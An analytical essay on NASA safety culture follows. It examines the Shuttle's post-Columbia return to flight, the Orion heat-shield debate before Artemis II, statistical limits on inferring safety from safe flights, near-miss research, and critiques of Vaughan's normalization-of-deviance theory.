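NASA appointed a panel under two former astronauts, Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, to judge whether it had met the 15 conditions for returning to flight. In June 2005 the panel decided NASA had fully met 12. It had not fully met the three physical ones, because it had not eliminated debris from the tank, had not toughened the Orbiter enough, and had no proven way to repair serious damage in orbit. The panel did not conclude that the Shuttle was unsafe to fly, but seven of its members added a separate, critical statement. They thought a series of launch dates, each only months away, had driven the work. NASA staff had told them they would have done the work differently if they had known the Shuttle would be grounded for two years.

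Discovery launched on STS-114 on 26 July 2005. NASA had removed the bipod ramps and fitted electric heaters to keep ice off the bare fittings. It had also added cameras, and just over two minutes into the flight one of them showed a large piece of foam breaking off the tank. The piece weighed about 0.9 pounds, roughly half as much as the one that hit Columbia. It came from a long ridge of foam that shielded cables and pipes on the side of the tank from the airflow. The foam missed the Orbiter, and by then the air was so thin that the piece would probably have hit with much less force.

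The Board had urged NASA to look "relentlessly for the next eroding O-ring, the next falling foam." NASA had considered removing this ridge before the flight but kept it because it had rarely shed foam. Managers had reasoned in much the same way after STS-112.

The day after the 2005 launch, program manager Bill Parsons admitted that NASA had been wrong about the ridge and said the Shuttle would not fly again until engineers had dealt with it. NASA grounded the fleet for almost a year, even though the foam had missed the heat shield. After a similar miss in 2002, it had assigned an action with a movable deadline.

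NASA also inspected the Orbiter more closely in orbit. Engineers at Johnson had not been able to get a photograph of Columbia two and a half years earlier, but Discovery's crew examined its heat shield with a camera on the end of a robot arm, and astronauts on the Space Station photographed its underside. The pictures showed strips of gap filler, a material that sits between the tiles, sticking out of the smooth belly, where they could have disturbed the airflow and increased the heating. Charles Camarda, a heat-shield researcher on the crew, called two engineers at NASA's Langley center, one of whom urged a spacewalk. An astronaut then pulled the strips out by hand during a spacewalk.

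### Two objections on the record

For the next flight, STS-121, NASA removed the ridge of foam. It left in place smaller wedges, called ice frost ramps, which covered brackets along the tank. NASA's analysts had placed the ramps in one of the worst categories on the risk matrix, as a hazard that would probably occur at some point in the program and could be catastrophic. At the Flight Readiness Review in June 2006, the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, both opposed flying until engineers had redesigned the ramps. By then NASA had restored the post of chief engineer, and Scolese held the technical authority that NASA had set up in response to the Board.

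Administrator Michael Griffin decided to launch. He argued that if foam damaged the heat shield, the crew would find the damage in orbit and could wait on the Station for a rescue flight, so the launch would risk an Orbiter but not the astronauts. He also thought more delay would crowd the remaining flights together before the Shuttle's planned retirement in 2010. O'Connor and Scolese put their objections in writing but did not try to block the launch, because they accepted that the crew could take refuge on the Station. Discovery lifted off on 4 July 2006, lost only small amounts of foam and came home safely.

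One can read this as a failure of the 2003 reforms. The Board had wanted technical decisions made by people who were not responsible for cost and schedule. In 2006 an Administrator responsible for both made the final decision, and the schedule was one of his reasons.

I think the more favorable reading is better, at least on the narrow question of normalization. Nobody at the review called the foam a maintenance issue, and the hazard kept its severe rating while the managers argued about it. The objections reached Griffin, the head of the agency, who overruled them, gave his reasons and took responsibility for the decision. He accepted a departure that everyone in the room still called dangerous, which is not normalization in Vaughan's sense. NASA later redesigned the ramps. The Shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia, the last in July 2011, without losing another orbiter.

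### Orion loses part of its heat shield

NASA's next vehicle for astronauts, the Orion capsule, again raised the question of whether the repairs had lasted. Orion's heat shield is 16.5 feet across and covered in Avcoat, a material designed to char and wear away in a controlled way as it heats. The Apollo capsules also used Avcoat, packed into a honeycomb of more than 360,000 cells. The honeycomb was slow to build, and in the heat shield made for Orion's first test flight in 2014, the seams between its sections cracked during manufacture. NASA and Lockheed Martin, which builds the capsule, replaced the honeycomb with 186 large blocks.

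The block shield first flew on Artemis I, an uncrewed trip around the Moon. When the capsule returned in December 2022, chunks of charred Avcoat were missing from more than 100 places. NASA's Office of Inspector General (2024) warned that the heat shield damage was among several anomalies that "pose significant risks to the safety of the crew" and needed to be resolved before anyone flew.

In December 2024 NASA announced that it had found the cause of the cracking in Orion's Avcoat heat shield. Orion had returned by a "skip" entry, dipping into the atmosphere, rising out of it and coming down again. Between the dips the heating fell, but gas kept forming inside the Avcoat. The outer layer was not porous enough to let the gas out, so pressure built up and cracked it. Engineers had tested the material before the flight at higher heating rates than it met during reentry, and at those rates a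 porous char formed and vented the gas. After the flight, they recreated the actual conditions in tests at the Ames center in California and saw the same cracking.

NASA had also blamed trapped gas for the 1990 foam loss, but only as a theory. This time engineers had reproduced the failure on the ground.

### The case for flying the same shield

Technicians had already installed the Artemis II shield, with the same blocks, before Artemis I flew, and replacing it would have meant a long delay. Pam Melroy, who oversaw the investigation as deputy administrator, told CNN that program managers sometimes have to trade off "cost, schedule and performance." According to *Artemis II's return to Earth will test Orion's biggest flaw* (Wattles, 2026), NASA saw uncertainty in every option. It argued that a new shield would bring its own uncertainties because the manufacturing process would have to change.

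NASA decided to keep the shield and change the flight path. Orion would come in more steeply and rise much less after its first dip, which would shorten the time the Avcoat spent in the conditions that had cracked it. NASA added that the Artemis I cabin had stayed in the mid-70s Fahrenheit, so a crew would have survived. It also said its teams had agreed unanimously that they could justify the flight. Jacobs, in *NASA will fly Artemis II with the same Orion heat shield*, reports that an independent review team and the NASA Engineering and Safety Center accepted the explanation of the cause. NASA had founded the center after Columbia to do independent technical work.

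Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the review team, told Wattles that Orion had "a deviant heat shield" and that NASA would not have chosen it for its astronauts. He still thought the agency understood the problem well enough to fly. In Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, Ed Pope, a heat-shield engineer who took no part in the investigation, said he expected the mission to succeed but put the chance of a heat-shield failure between one in five and one in 50. He pointed out that NASA knew how to make a better shield, since it planned one for Artemis III.

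The most persistent critic was Camarda, the astronaut from STS-114. NASA invited him to a meeting about the heat shield at its headquarters on 8 January 2026. In Camarda (2026), *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, he complains that NASA did not let him present his case. Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions* quotes an account that is more favorable to NASA but gives the same order of events. Administrator Jared Isaacman opened by saying that he accepted the decision to fly, and hoped that access to the agency's experts would ease the critics' concerns.

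Camarda compared the decision with both Shuttle accidents and cited Vaughan on engineers who serve program managers' needs. The Space Review's *Normalization of deviance*, an essay on how people underestimate threats, included a photograph of the Artemis I heat shield. Some parts of Camarda's case are stronger than others.

- **The model.** NASA judged the risk of cracking partly with its Crack Indicator Tool, which engineers had calibrated on samples four to six inches wide. Camarda objected that they were applying it to a shield 16.5 feet across and calling the results "conservative," the word engineers had used for Crater, the tile-damage model, in 2003. The parallel is a good one, though he exaggerates it. He says that engineers stretched Crater more than 6,000-fold in size, while the Board's figure was about 400.
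- **Early warnings.** He says that a 2019 test at Ames had already cracked Avcoat and broken pieces off, and that the program dismissed the result. When he raised this at the meeting, a senior NASA official replied that "Hindsight is 20/20." He also says that Johnson engineers filed a formal dissent against giving up the honeycomb.
- **The reviewers.** By his account, the Engineering and Safety Center had no money for significant tests, and the leader of the independent team told its members that their report would contain no dissent. NASA published that report almost entirely blacked out.
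- **The timing.** He cites a chart from the center which, he says, shows that 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large pieces came off during the first pulse of heating, before the skip. Changing the path, he concluded, would do little.

The early warnings come closest to Vaughan's mechanism. If Camarda is right about the 2019 test, engineers saw a departure from the design and accepted it before Artemis I flew. His account of the reviewers, if accurate, would also mean that NASA had returned to an old habit, since the Board had advised leaders to play devil's advocate when everyone agreed. But these are only Camarda's claims, and he had one day to read the technical documents.

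NASA's response to the heat shield problem on Artemis I fits the concept less well, because the shield never came to be treated as routine. NASA spent about two years investigating the cause, changed the conditions of the next flight, and ordered a different material for the one after. The shield was the most disputed part of the mission, and a reviewer who supported the launch still called it deviant.

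### What Artemis II showed

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 with four astronauts, went around the Moon, and splashed down off San Diego on 10 April. Before the flight, Orion's program manager, Howard Hu, said in National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* that he expected some loss of char, though much less than on Artemis I. Divers photographed the heat shield in the water, and NASA (2026) reported that the losses were fewer and smaller than on Artemis I. In October, after closer inspection, NASA (2026) counted nine spots with char loss, against 103 on Artemis I, and attributed the improvement to the new reentry path.

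The count is a fair test of Camarda's argument about timing. If the first pulse of heating caused 40 percent of the losses and the new path didn't change that pulse, about 40 spots should have remained. That estimate is rough, because his percentage covered only the larger pieces and the new path may have changed the first pulse too. But the actual count, nine, was far lower, so NASA's explanation fits the result better than his. NASA had also predicted the result, which nobody managed to do with the foam in 22 years of flights.

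The result is much weaker evidence about the odds NASA accepted when it put a crew on board. Pope's estimate implied an 80 to 98 percent chance of a safe return, so he expected one too. The result also doesn't settle whether NASA gave dissenters a fair hearing.

Since August, engineers at Marshall have been X-raying the Artemis II heat shield and cutting samples from it. OKDIARIO's *Del 103 al 9* (2026) reports that the capsule for Artemis III, due to fly in 2027, already has a shield made of more permeable Avcoat. NASA had earlier worried about the uncertainties of changing the manufacturing process, and that worry now applies to the Artemis III shield.

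## When is a run of safe outcomes evidence of safety?

Artemis II was a single flight. By the time Columbia launched in January 2003, the managers who kept the Shuttle flying with foam loss could point to 112 flights without a disaster caused by foam. That record is some evidence of safety, and simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much.

### What 112 flights can rule out

Suppose that every flight carries the same chance, p, of a disaster caused by foam, and that one flight's outcome has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single flight escapes disaster is 1 − p, so the chance that all 112 escape is (1 − p)^112. If p is large, such a run is very unlikely. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce the run less than 5 percent of the time. The limit is therefore the value that solves this equation:

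(1 − p)^112 = 0.05

The 112th root of 0.05 is about 0.974, so p is about 0.026. At 95 percent confidence, the record excludes only a risk above about 2.6 percent per flight, or one disaster in 38 flights. (Challenger is one of the 112. Its O-rings destroyed it before its heat shield could face re-entry, so strictly the count should be 111, but the limit barely moves.)

The risk may have been far lower than 2.6 percent, but safe flights alone could not show that. If it had been 2.6 percent, NASA would have had nearly a one-in-four chance of losing an Orbiter during the ten missions it needed to fly by February 2004.

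The table works in the other direction, from a supposed risk to the chance of seeing 112 flights without a disaster.

| Supposed risk per flight | Chance of 112 safe flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 32% |
| 1 in 50 | 10% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.3% |

The record is good evidence against a risk of one in 20. It hardly helps distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000, because a long safe run is likely at either rate.

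NASA staff had disagreed over a wider range than that. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Challenger commission's report, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the same arithmetic, it would take about 300 safe flights to rule out a risk of 1 in 100, and about 300,000 to rule out a risk of 1 in 100,000.

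### Counting losses instead of flights

Nobody saw the bipod ramp lose foam on most of the 112 flights, so those flights revealed little about the damage a large piece could do. Each known ramp loss is one trial, and the tank's manager counted three at the October 2002 review. If q is the chance that a ramp loss destroys the Orbiter, the 95 percent upper limit on q comes from (1 − q)^3 = 0.05, which gives q = 0.63. Three safe losses therefore rule out only a chance of disaster above 63 percent per loss.

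Counting the four losses NASA knew about, including the one on STS-112, lowers the limit to 53 percent. Analysts found two more on old film after the accident, and counting all six lowers it to 39 percent. Nobody at NASA believed that a ramp loss was anywhere near that dangerous, and it probably wasn't. But there were too few safe landings to show this, so the belief had to come from knowledge of foam and heat shields.

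The limit per flight is relevant before a launch, when managers can fairly reason that a ramp loss is unlikely. The limit per loss is relevant once a ramp has lost foam. By 17 January 2003, engineers had seen on film that foam had hit Columbia's wing, so they needed to know how often such a strike would be fatal. Columbia's crew was told that the same thing had happened on other flights, but that reassurance rested on only a handful of cases.

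### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation so far favors NASA because it assumes that every flight tested the same system, when NASA in fact kept changing the tank. The seven known ramp losses, including Columbia's, involved three versions of the tank, from the original to the "super lightweight" one that flew on STS-112. NASA also changed the gas in much of the foam and the design of the ramp. A manager who counted only the latest 50 flights as comparable would have to raise the limit from 2.6 percent to 5.8 percent per flight.

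Changes can also reduce the risk. After Columbia, NASA gave crews ways to inspect and repair the heat shield and a plan for rescue. Its analysts added these to their model of Shuttle risk, as Hamlin describes. Averaging the flights before and after these changes would misstate the risk in both periods.

Without photographs, a ramp loss could go unnoticed but a disaster could not, so nobody knows how many trials there were. If about four more losses went unseen, as the rate on photographed flights suggests, the Shuttle had survived ten by the end of 2002, which would lower the limit to 26 percent per loss. The gaps in the film therefore made ramp foam losses look rarer than they were and hid some evidence that a single loss was usually harmless.

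Other evidence can fill some gaps. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had pictures of foam shedding on 65 of the 79 missions with usable imagery, and it inferred shedding on the others from pits in the tiles.

The most damaging assumption is that foam strikes are all much alike. An Orbiter came back with an average of 143 pits and gouges in its tiles, 31 of them over an inch across. That is about 16,000 over 112 flights, probably most of them from foam. So NASA managers in 2002 had good reason to conclude that an ordinary foam hit on a tile was survivable.

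A large block of foam hit an RCC panel on Columbia, and in the Board's history none of the earlier ramp losses led to a known hit on RCC. The piece from STS-112 hit a booster, and it came off much earlier in the ascent, when Atlantis was still flying at three-quarters of the speed of sound. NASA had no trials of a late strike by ramp foam on RCC, so its record of safe outcomes could not rule out any failure rate for that kind of strike.

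### Feynman's cracked bridge

Feynman objected to a subtler use of experience, in which engineers treated damage as a measure of safety. When officials cleared Challenger's last flight, they considered the O-ring erosion from the January 1985 launch, which had reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so they concluded that they had "a safety factor of three."

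Feynman called this a strange use of the term "safety factor." A safety factor allows for unexpected loads or weak materials in a structure that is working as designed. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings were not designed to erode, so in Feynman's words erosion "was a clue that something was wrong." Nobody knew why the erosion was deeper on some flights than on others, so the record did not rule out erosion three times as deep on the next flight.

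NASA had a formula for O-ring erosion, in which the depth rose with the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the ring. Feynman noted that engineers had obtained the 0.58 by fitting a line to scattered data. Some points were twice the predicted value and others half, so a ring could erode twice as deep as the formula predicted. The formula also did not account for the strength of the gas jet, which depended on unpredictable holes in the putty. Feynman objected to engineers "believing the answer" from such a model, though he did not mind them using one.

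He then compared the launches to Russian roulette, in which the first safe shot "is little comfort for the next." The numbers suit the foam well. A player who spins a six-chambered revolver before each shot has a one-in-three chance of surviving six shots. If every ramp loss had been as dangerous as one of those shots, six safe losses in a row would still have been unremarkable. (The seventh known loss destroyed Columbia. One in seven is far too small a sample to give a reliable rate, but it is consistent with roulette odds.)

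A few safe outcomes are some evidence of safety, but not much. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that a ramp loss has a one-in-six or a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying the Orbiter. After one safe loss, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, lowers the probability of the dangerous case from 50 percent to 45 percent. After six safe losses, it is 25 percent, and the manager should still put the chance that the next loss will destroy the Orbiter at about 4 percent.

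The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected the comparison to Russian roulette as "only possible in hindsight." Someone playing Russian roulette knows they may be about to die, but NASA's staff judged the problems one launch at a time, and each launch seemed safe. Fixes for the O-rings and the foam were under way, but nobody hurried them because nobody thought either problem would stop a flight.

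This answers a charge about what people knew, and on that point the Board has the better evidence. It does not affect Feynman's point about inference, which the Board shares. The Board's report says that NASA turned anomalies into "a safety margin" and used them to justify accepting more damage. NASA's managers could have been gambling without realizing it. People could have worked out the odds without an accident, and Feynman's objection to the safety factor would have been just as valid in 1985, the year before the Challenger accident.

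### When damage can count as knowledge

Feynman found the same drift in the Shuttle's main engines, where the case for accepting damage was better. Turbine blades in a fuel pump kept cracking. The original rule, which NASA seems to have taken from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), let an engine run for half as long as two test engines had run without failure. The FAA counted a crack as a failure, but NASA's limit for the blades ended up at 1,375 seconds of full power, the point at which a crack had already appeared in a test. Some people then argued that only a broken blade should count as a failure, which meant that no engine had ever failed. Cracks became "merely a maintenance problem," much as foam damage did.

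Feynman conceded that this might be true. Inspectors could check the blades between flights and replace the cracked ones, and three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades without a blade breaking. He wanted to know whether cracks always grew slowly enough, and more tests could have answered that. For the foam, nobody could inspect the inside of the next tank's ramp, and nobody had fired a large block of it at a wing panel.

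Feynman also showed how to estimate a risk from a record that included failures. The main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in tests and flights and had failed seriously about 16 times. Thirteen of those failures came in the first half of the running time and three in the second, so the engineers were evidently fixing problems. Feynman guessed that at least one more unexpected failure would come in the next 250,000 seconds. Since an engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, that is one failure in 500 engine-missions. NASA's managers put the figure at 1 in 100,000. Feynman's estimate is still a guess, but readers can check it against the record of failures.

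Measurements from safe flights can also provide more evidence than a count of landings, because they can show whether a flight came within a few degrees of the limit or stayed far below it. Instruments recorded the temperature of an Orbiter's structure at selected points under the heat shield. *Estimates of the Orbiter RSI Thermal Protection System Thermal Reliability* (Kolodziej and Rasky, 2003) used such readings to estimate how reliable the shield was at particular positions. The method compares the spread of the loads on a part with the load it can bear.

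### The 1990 tile study

The study of the heat-shield tiles that NASA commissioned from Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck used the same principle on a larger scale. In the journal version, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1994), in *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*, divided the Orbiter's surface into zones. For each zone they estimated four probabilities:

- that a tile comes off, because of a debris hit or a poor bond
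- that neighboring tiles follow once the first has gone
- that heat burns through the skin, given the size of the bare patch
- that a critical system then fails

Multiplying the probabilities along this chain gives the risk to the Orbiter from tiles in the zone. The model quantified the kind of luck that had saved STS-27R. Safe flights could also supply data for the early steps, since technicians counted the debris hits and lost tiles after every landing.

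This made the estimate of one in 1,000 possible after so few flights. Establishing from the landings alone that the risk was no higher would have taken about 3,000 flights.

NASA's response to Paté-Cornell's results seems to have varied by center. According to Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003), Kennedy specially tested the zones she had identified as most critical. She heard that Marshall had reinforced the attachment of the tank's foam and that managers at Johnson had seen no reason to change their tile maintenance. This is her account, and part of it is secondhand. Even if Marshall did strengthen the foam's attachment, the ramp kept losing pieces.

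NASA had a history of distrusting such calculations. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* quotes Will Willoughby, head of reliability and safety during the Apollo program, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything." He thought engineers reduced risk by taking care in the design, and his view prevailed while NASA designed and built the Shuttle. The tile paper was a finalist for an operations research prize in 1993, but that recognition did not change much either. SpaceDaily (2003) reported that the paper's publisher made it available again five days after Columbia broke up.

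A chain of probabilities covers only the hazards included in it, and this one left out the RCC panels. Paté-Cornell herself thought first of tiles after the accident. She told the magazine that in 27 earlier flights Columbia's tiles had never faced "pieces of stuff" like the foam that fell off. But ramp foam had left the program's largest tile gouge on Columbia in 1992, though the Board had not yet published the history of ramp foam when she spoke.

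### What people conclude from near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people discount a lucky escape by the right amount, with students as well as NASA employees and contractors. In the first study, participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and both quite differently from the one who failed. The NASA employees and contractors did this too.

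In further experiments, participants chose how much risk to take themselves. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same failure data and added a paragraph about a near miss for only one. People who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more often.

Dillon and Tinsley found that the near-miss group did not necessarily think failure was any less probable, but felt safer at the same odds. Their sense of safety therefore may not have come from a sensible Bayesian update, in which they lowered their estimate of the danger after seeing that nothing went wrong. This matters for NASA because a manager could sign a paper calling foam an accepted risk while feeling little danger.

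Later experiments moved from spacecraft to hurricanes. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people who knew about earlier lucky escapes prepared less for the next storm. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that this held for professional risk experts as well as the general public. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) extended the work to hurricane evacuations, cruises in hurricane season and oil rigs in the path of a storm.

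These later papers also examine why a near miss sometimes alarms people. In an account of the research on PreventionWeb, a near miss is "resilient" if people read it as proof that the system can withstand the hazard, and "vulnerable" if they read it as proof that the system nearly failed. If a tree happens to stop a mudslide short of a house, one owner might decide the site is safe and another might move out.

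AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* reports that stressing the luck in a near miss only keeps people from becoming less careful. People who hear about a vulnerable near miss take about as many precautions as people who hear of none, and people who hear about a resilient one take substantially fewer. On this evidence, a memo warning that STS-112 had been lucky might only have returned NASA's managers to the caution they would have had without the flight.

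Much of this work comes from the same small group of researchers and uses invented scenarios, in which participants' choices have no real consequences. A survey of agriculture students in Ireland, *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, suggests the opposite. The 106 students who had had a close call on a farm in the past year, about a quarter of the sample, tended to see farm work as more dangerous than the others did. People probably learn more from their own close call than from reading about someone else's. But students who do the most hazardous jobs may have both more close calls and a better idea of the danger, so the survey can't show that the close calls taught them anything.

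### Organizations that learn

Field studies suggest that organizations learn from some near misses. Dillon, Peter Madsen and a NASA colleague, Edward Rogers, examined a database of in-flight anomalies from uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that NASA was more likely to recognize near misses, and less likely to pass them off as successes, when its leaders stressed the project's importance and emphasized safety over other goals. The study is observational, and leaders may stress safety when other things are also improving.

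Airlines offer a harder test, because they are already very safe and have few accidents to learn from. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, asked whether airlines could learn from near misses instead. The sample was 64 airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to SL Enterprise's *BYU study*. The airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but they learned from near misses only where the signs of risk were obvious. Crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of flights, and errors that common rarely look like warnings. Similarly, NASA had grounded the Shuttle for cracked engine parts but not for foam.

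Some institutions look for the less obvious cases. Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* follows airline safety investigators who collect and interpret small failures. According to the LSE blog's review of the book, they have rules that make it easier for people to report their own errors, and rules of thumb for judging which fleeting deviations matter. But spotting a near miss is not enough if someone else can decide what it means, as NASA's photo analysts found after STS-112.

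## Does the concept explain accidents, or only describe them afterwards?

Research on near misses shows that people often learn too little from a lucky escape. Vaughan goes further, arguing that NASA came to accept warning signs through its own reviews, and that this helped destroy two Shuttles. Some critics say the concept can be applied only in hindsight or excuses managers too easily, and others have explained the same gradual acceptance of risk in different terms.

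### Thousands of accepted risks

After an accident, investigators can nearly always find a warning that somebody accepted. But NASA had accepted many risks. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted waivers for 3,233 parts whose failure would destroy the Orbiter and kill its crew.

Almost none of these 3,233 waivers ended in disaster. The Shuttle flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing an Orbiter. Even if foam counts as one of the waivers, an observer in 2002 who treated each waiver as a sign of a coming accident would therefore have been right once and wrong more than 3,000 times. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board partly concedes this, writing that the significance of the foam and the O-rings "became clear only in retrospect."

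The figure overstates the problem, though. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical part, even if the part had never malfunctioned. The O-rings and the foam belonged to a smaller group of parts that had repeatedly violated their design requirements. The Board did not count that group, so its report can't show how often normalization ends in an accident.

An older theory has the same gap. Barry Turner, whose work the Board cites, studied 85 accidents and disasters and found that each had a long incubation period in which people ignored or misread the hazards. Because he did not also study organizations that ignored similar warnings and came to no harm, his count cannot show how dangerous an incubation period is.

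Vaughan's best reply is that NASA did not accept every fault. It halted flights over faulty wiring and cracked parts in tie-rod assemblies, sometimes for months. The same agency, under the same schedule pressure, treated these faults differently from foam because engineers could see how they might lead to the loss of a mission. The comparison can be made without knowing which fault later killed a crew, but someone has to judge how clear each warning was, and a fair judge would have to do that without knowing the outcome.

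Before Columbia, outsiders had also criticized NASA's habits. In 1988, a committee reviewing the Shuttle's risk management found that waiver decisions were subjective and had few consistent criteria. It wrote that NASA's reasons for keeping critical items "appear biased toward proving that the design is 'safe.'" The 1999 assessment team also warned about relying on past success. As far as the Board's account shows, neither group singled out foam. They could see how NASA was accepting risks, but they could not tell which risk would destroy a Shuttle.

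### Culture or power

Charles Perrow, the sociologist who argued that accidents are inevitable in some complex technologies, objected to substituting culture for power as an explanation. In his view, managers prevailed over engineers because they had the authority to, and an explanation based on shared beliefs hides this. Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, similarly argues that talk about "safety culture" obscures the conflicting interests inside organizations and often shifts responsibility to the workers with the least authority. She lists Vaughan with Perrow among the sociologists who are skeptical of such talk, and does not direct her criticism at Vaughan.

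Thiokol's engineers blamed particular managers. Boisjoly, in *Ethical Decisions*, calls the managers' private caucus the night before the launch an "unethical decision-making forum." Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Challenger launch, gives a business motive in his 2009 memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings*. *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), an essay that compares his memoir with Vaughan's book, reports that NASA was considering a second supplier of booster motors and had delayed signing a large contract with Thiokol. Together, these could have cost the company more than a billion dollars.

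In McDonald's reconstruction of the caucus, no engineer spoke in favor of launching. A senior vice president called for "a management decision" and told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. McDonald refused to sign the new recommendation, so his boss signed it. The essay argues that criticism of the launch decision is not hindsight, because the engineers had held specific, evidence-based concerns for at least a year.

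Allinson's *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998) is harsher. He quotes Vaughan's own statement that top NASA officials had purposefully weakened the internal safety system, and asks how the result can then be a mistake. He points to choices that had nothing to do with routine: NASA picked Thiokol's booster design although it ranked last of four on engineering, and nobody told the astronauts that engineers had objected to the launch. He also rejects rule-following as a defense, because an emergency can require people to break rules. Senior managers testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known of the engineers' resistance.

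Vaughan replies that even NASA's most outspoken critics, including McDonald and Boisjoly, did not accuse anyone of knowingly breaking safety rules or risking lives that night to keep to the schedule. This answers the charge that managers deliberately put the schedule ahead of safety, but not Allinson's charge, since people can be badly negligent without knowing it.

Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, found most of Vaughan's book persuasive, but objected that her case that nobody misbehaved often comes down to showing that people followed the rules, which "tends to assume what needs to be proven." He adds that she seems to have had limited access to events inside Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried before the launch than the record shows. His evidence is circumstantial. When NASA asked about the cold, the engineers recommended against launching,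 which was extremely unusual, even though they lacked hard data.

The best evidence against blaming individuals is that NASA lost Columbia, seventeen years after Challenger, following a similar series of decisions by new managers. Vaughan reports that the managers responsible for the flawed decisions before Challenger had either moved to other jobs or retired early. This evidence does little to weaken Perrow's objection, however, because the new managers had the same authority over their engineers.

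The Board's chapter comparing the two accidents, which Vaughan wrote, gives power a larger role than his objection suggests. It describes the engineers' obstacles as "political and organizational," and says that hierarchy determined whose information counted. After the Columbia accident, reporters asked engineers at Langley why they had not taken their worries about the landing gear to the program's managers. They answered that people "need to stick to their expertise." Nobody had ordered them to keep quiet. A sociologist could just as reasonably call this power as culture.

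For Challenger, the two explanations apply at different times. In the years before the accident, engineers helped to accept the erosion without being overruled by managers, and McDonald represented Thiokol at the readiness reviews for several launches. On the night before the launch, the engineers recommended against launching in the cold, and Thiokol's managers reversed that recommendation under pressure from the company's largest customer. Normalization helps explain why the engineers had no cold-weather test data, since the earlier reviews had made such tests a low priority, but it doesn't explain why the managers' vote overrode a warning that lacked data.

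The disagreement affects what should be done about such accidents. Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that the threat of punishment fails when deviance has come to seem normal, because people can't be deterred from a violation they don't see. If Allinson is right, personal liability might have made Thiokol's executives hesitate. Both could be partly right, because an executive who thinks a decision is acceptable may still look at it again if he is personally liable for it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also wanted individuals held accountable, but thought that retirements and transfers alone could not solve NASA's problems.

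### How well foam fits

Vaughan's theory begins with people who notice a possible danger, and memos show that the O-ring engineers did. The Board found no similar record of growing concern about foam, and NASA had expected tile damage before the first launch. One could therefore argue that NASA made a bad assumption at the start and kept it for 22 years, with no early alarm to normalize.

The Board's chapter overstates how alike the two cases were. It says that decisions about foam and O-rings followed "identical trajectories," then lists some important differences. It also calls the strike on STS-112 "the biggest foam hit to date," although a longer piece came off in 1992.

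Vaughan measures deviance against an organization's own standards, and NASA's specifications prohibited foam shedding. NASA also recognized the early losses of ramp foam it knew about as anomalies at the time. The foam case therefore fits the part of the theory about official decisions. There is much less evidence for the part about worried engineers gradually becoming reassured.

Memos can't be evidence for or against the theory if worried memos and the absence of them both count as support. One could count their absence as support by arguing that the lack of concern shows how completely NASA had normalized foam. The Board comes close to this argument when it describes the belief that foam was harmless as "ingrained." The record of labels and closures is better evidence because it could have turned out differently.

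Columbia was a chance to test the theory on an accident that Vaughan had not used to build it, but she worked for the investigation herself. She was there from February to September 2003, first as a consultant and then on the research and writing staff. She writes in *NASA Revisited* that people regarded her as an expert on Shuttle accidents because of her Challenger book. She also says the Board looked systematically for similarities and differences between the two accidents and found few differences. That finding would count for more if someone without a stake in the theory had made the comparison.

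### Three rival accounts

William Starbuck and Frances Milliken published *Fine-tuning the Odds until Something Breaks* in 1988, eight years before Vaughan's book. In their account, repeated success makes people more confident that the next attempt will succeed. Engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, keep adjusting the system based on that experience. The adjustments gradually lower the odds of success until a serious failure occurs. The Board cites the paper to support its own account of the foam and the O-rings.

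In 1997, Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described how work migrates toward the boundary of safe operation. Workers have some freedom in how they do a job, but pressure to save money and effort pushes them toward cheaper and easier methods. Each step looks sensible locally, and defenses such as backup equipment hide how close the whole system is to an accident. This migration can happen without anyone holding a review or declaring anything acceptable.

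Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) is about the April 1994 accident in which American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Snook found that each unit had adapted the written procedures to its own routine while assuming that the others still followed them. He called this gradual departure from procedure "practical drift."

All three accounts end in an accident after a long period of apparent safety, so the accident alone can't distinguish them from Vaughan's. They differ in what an investigator should find in the years before it.

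| Account | What changes | What an investigator should find |
|---|---|---|
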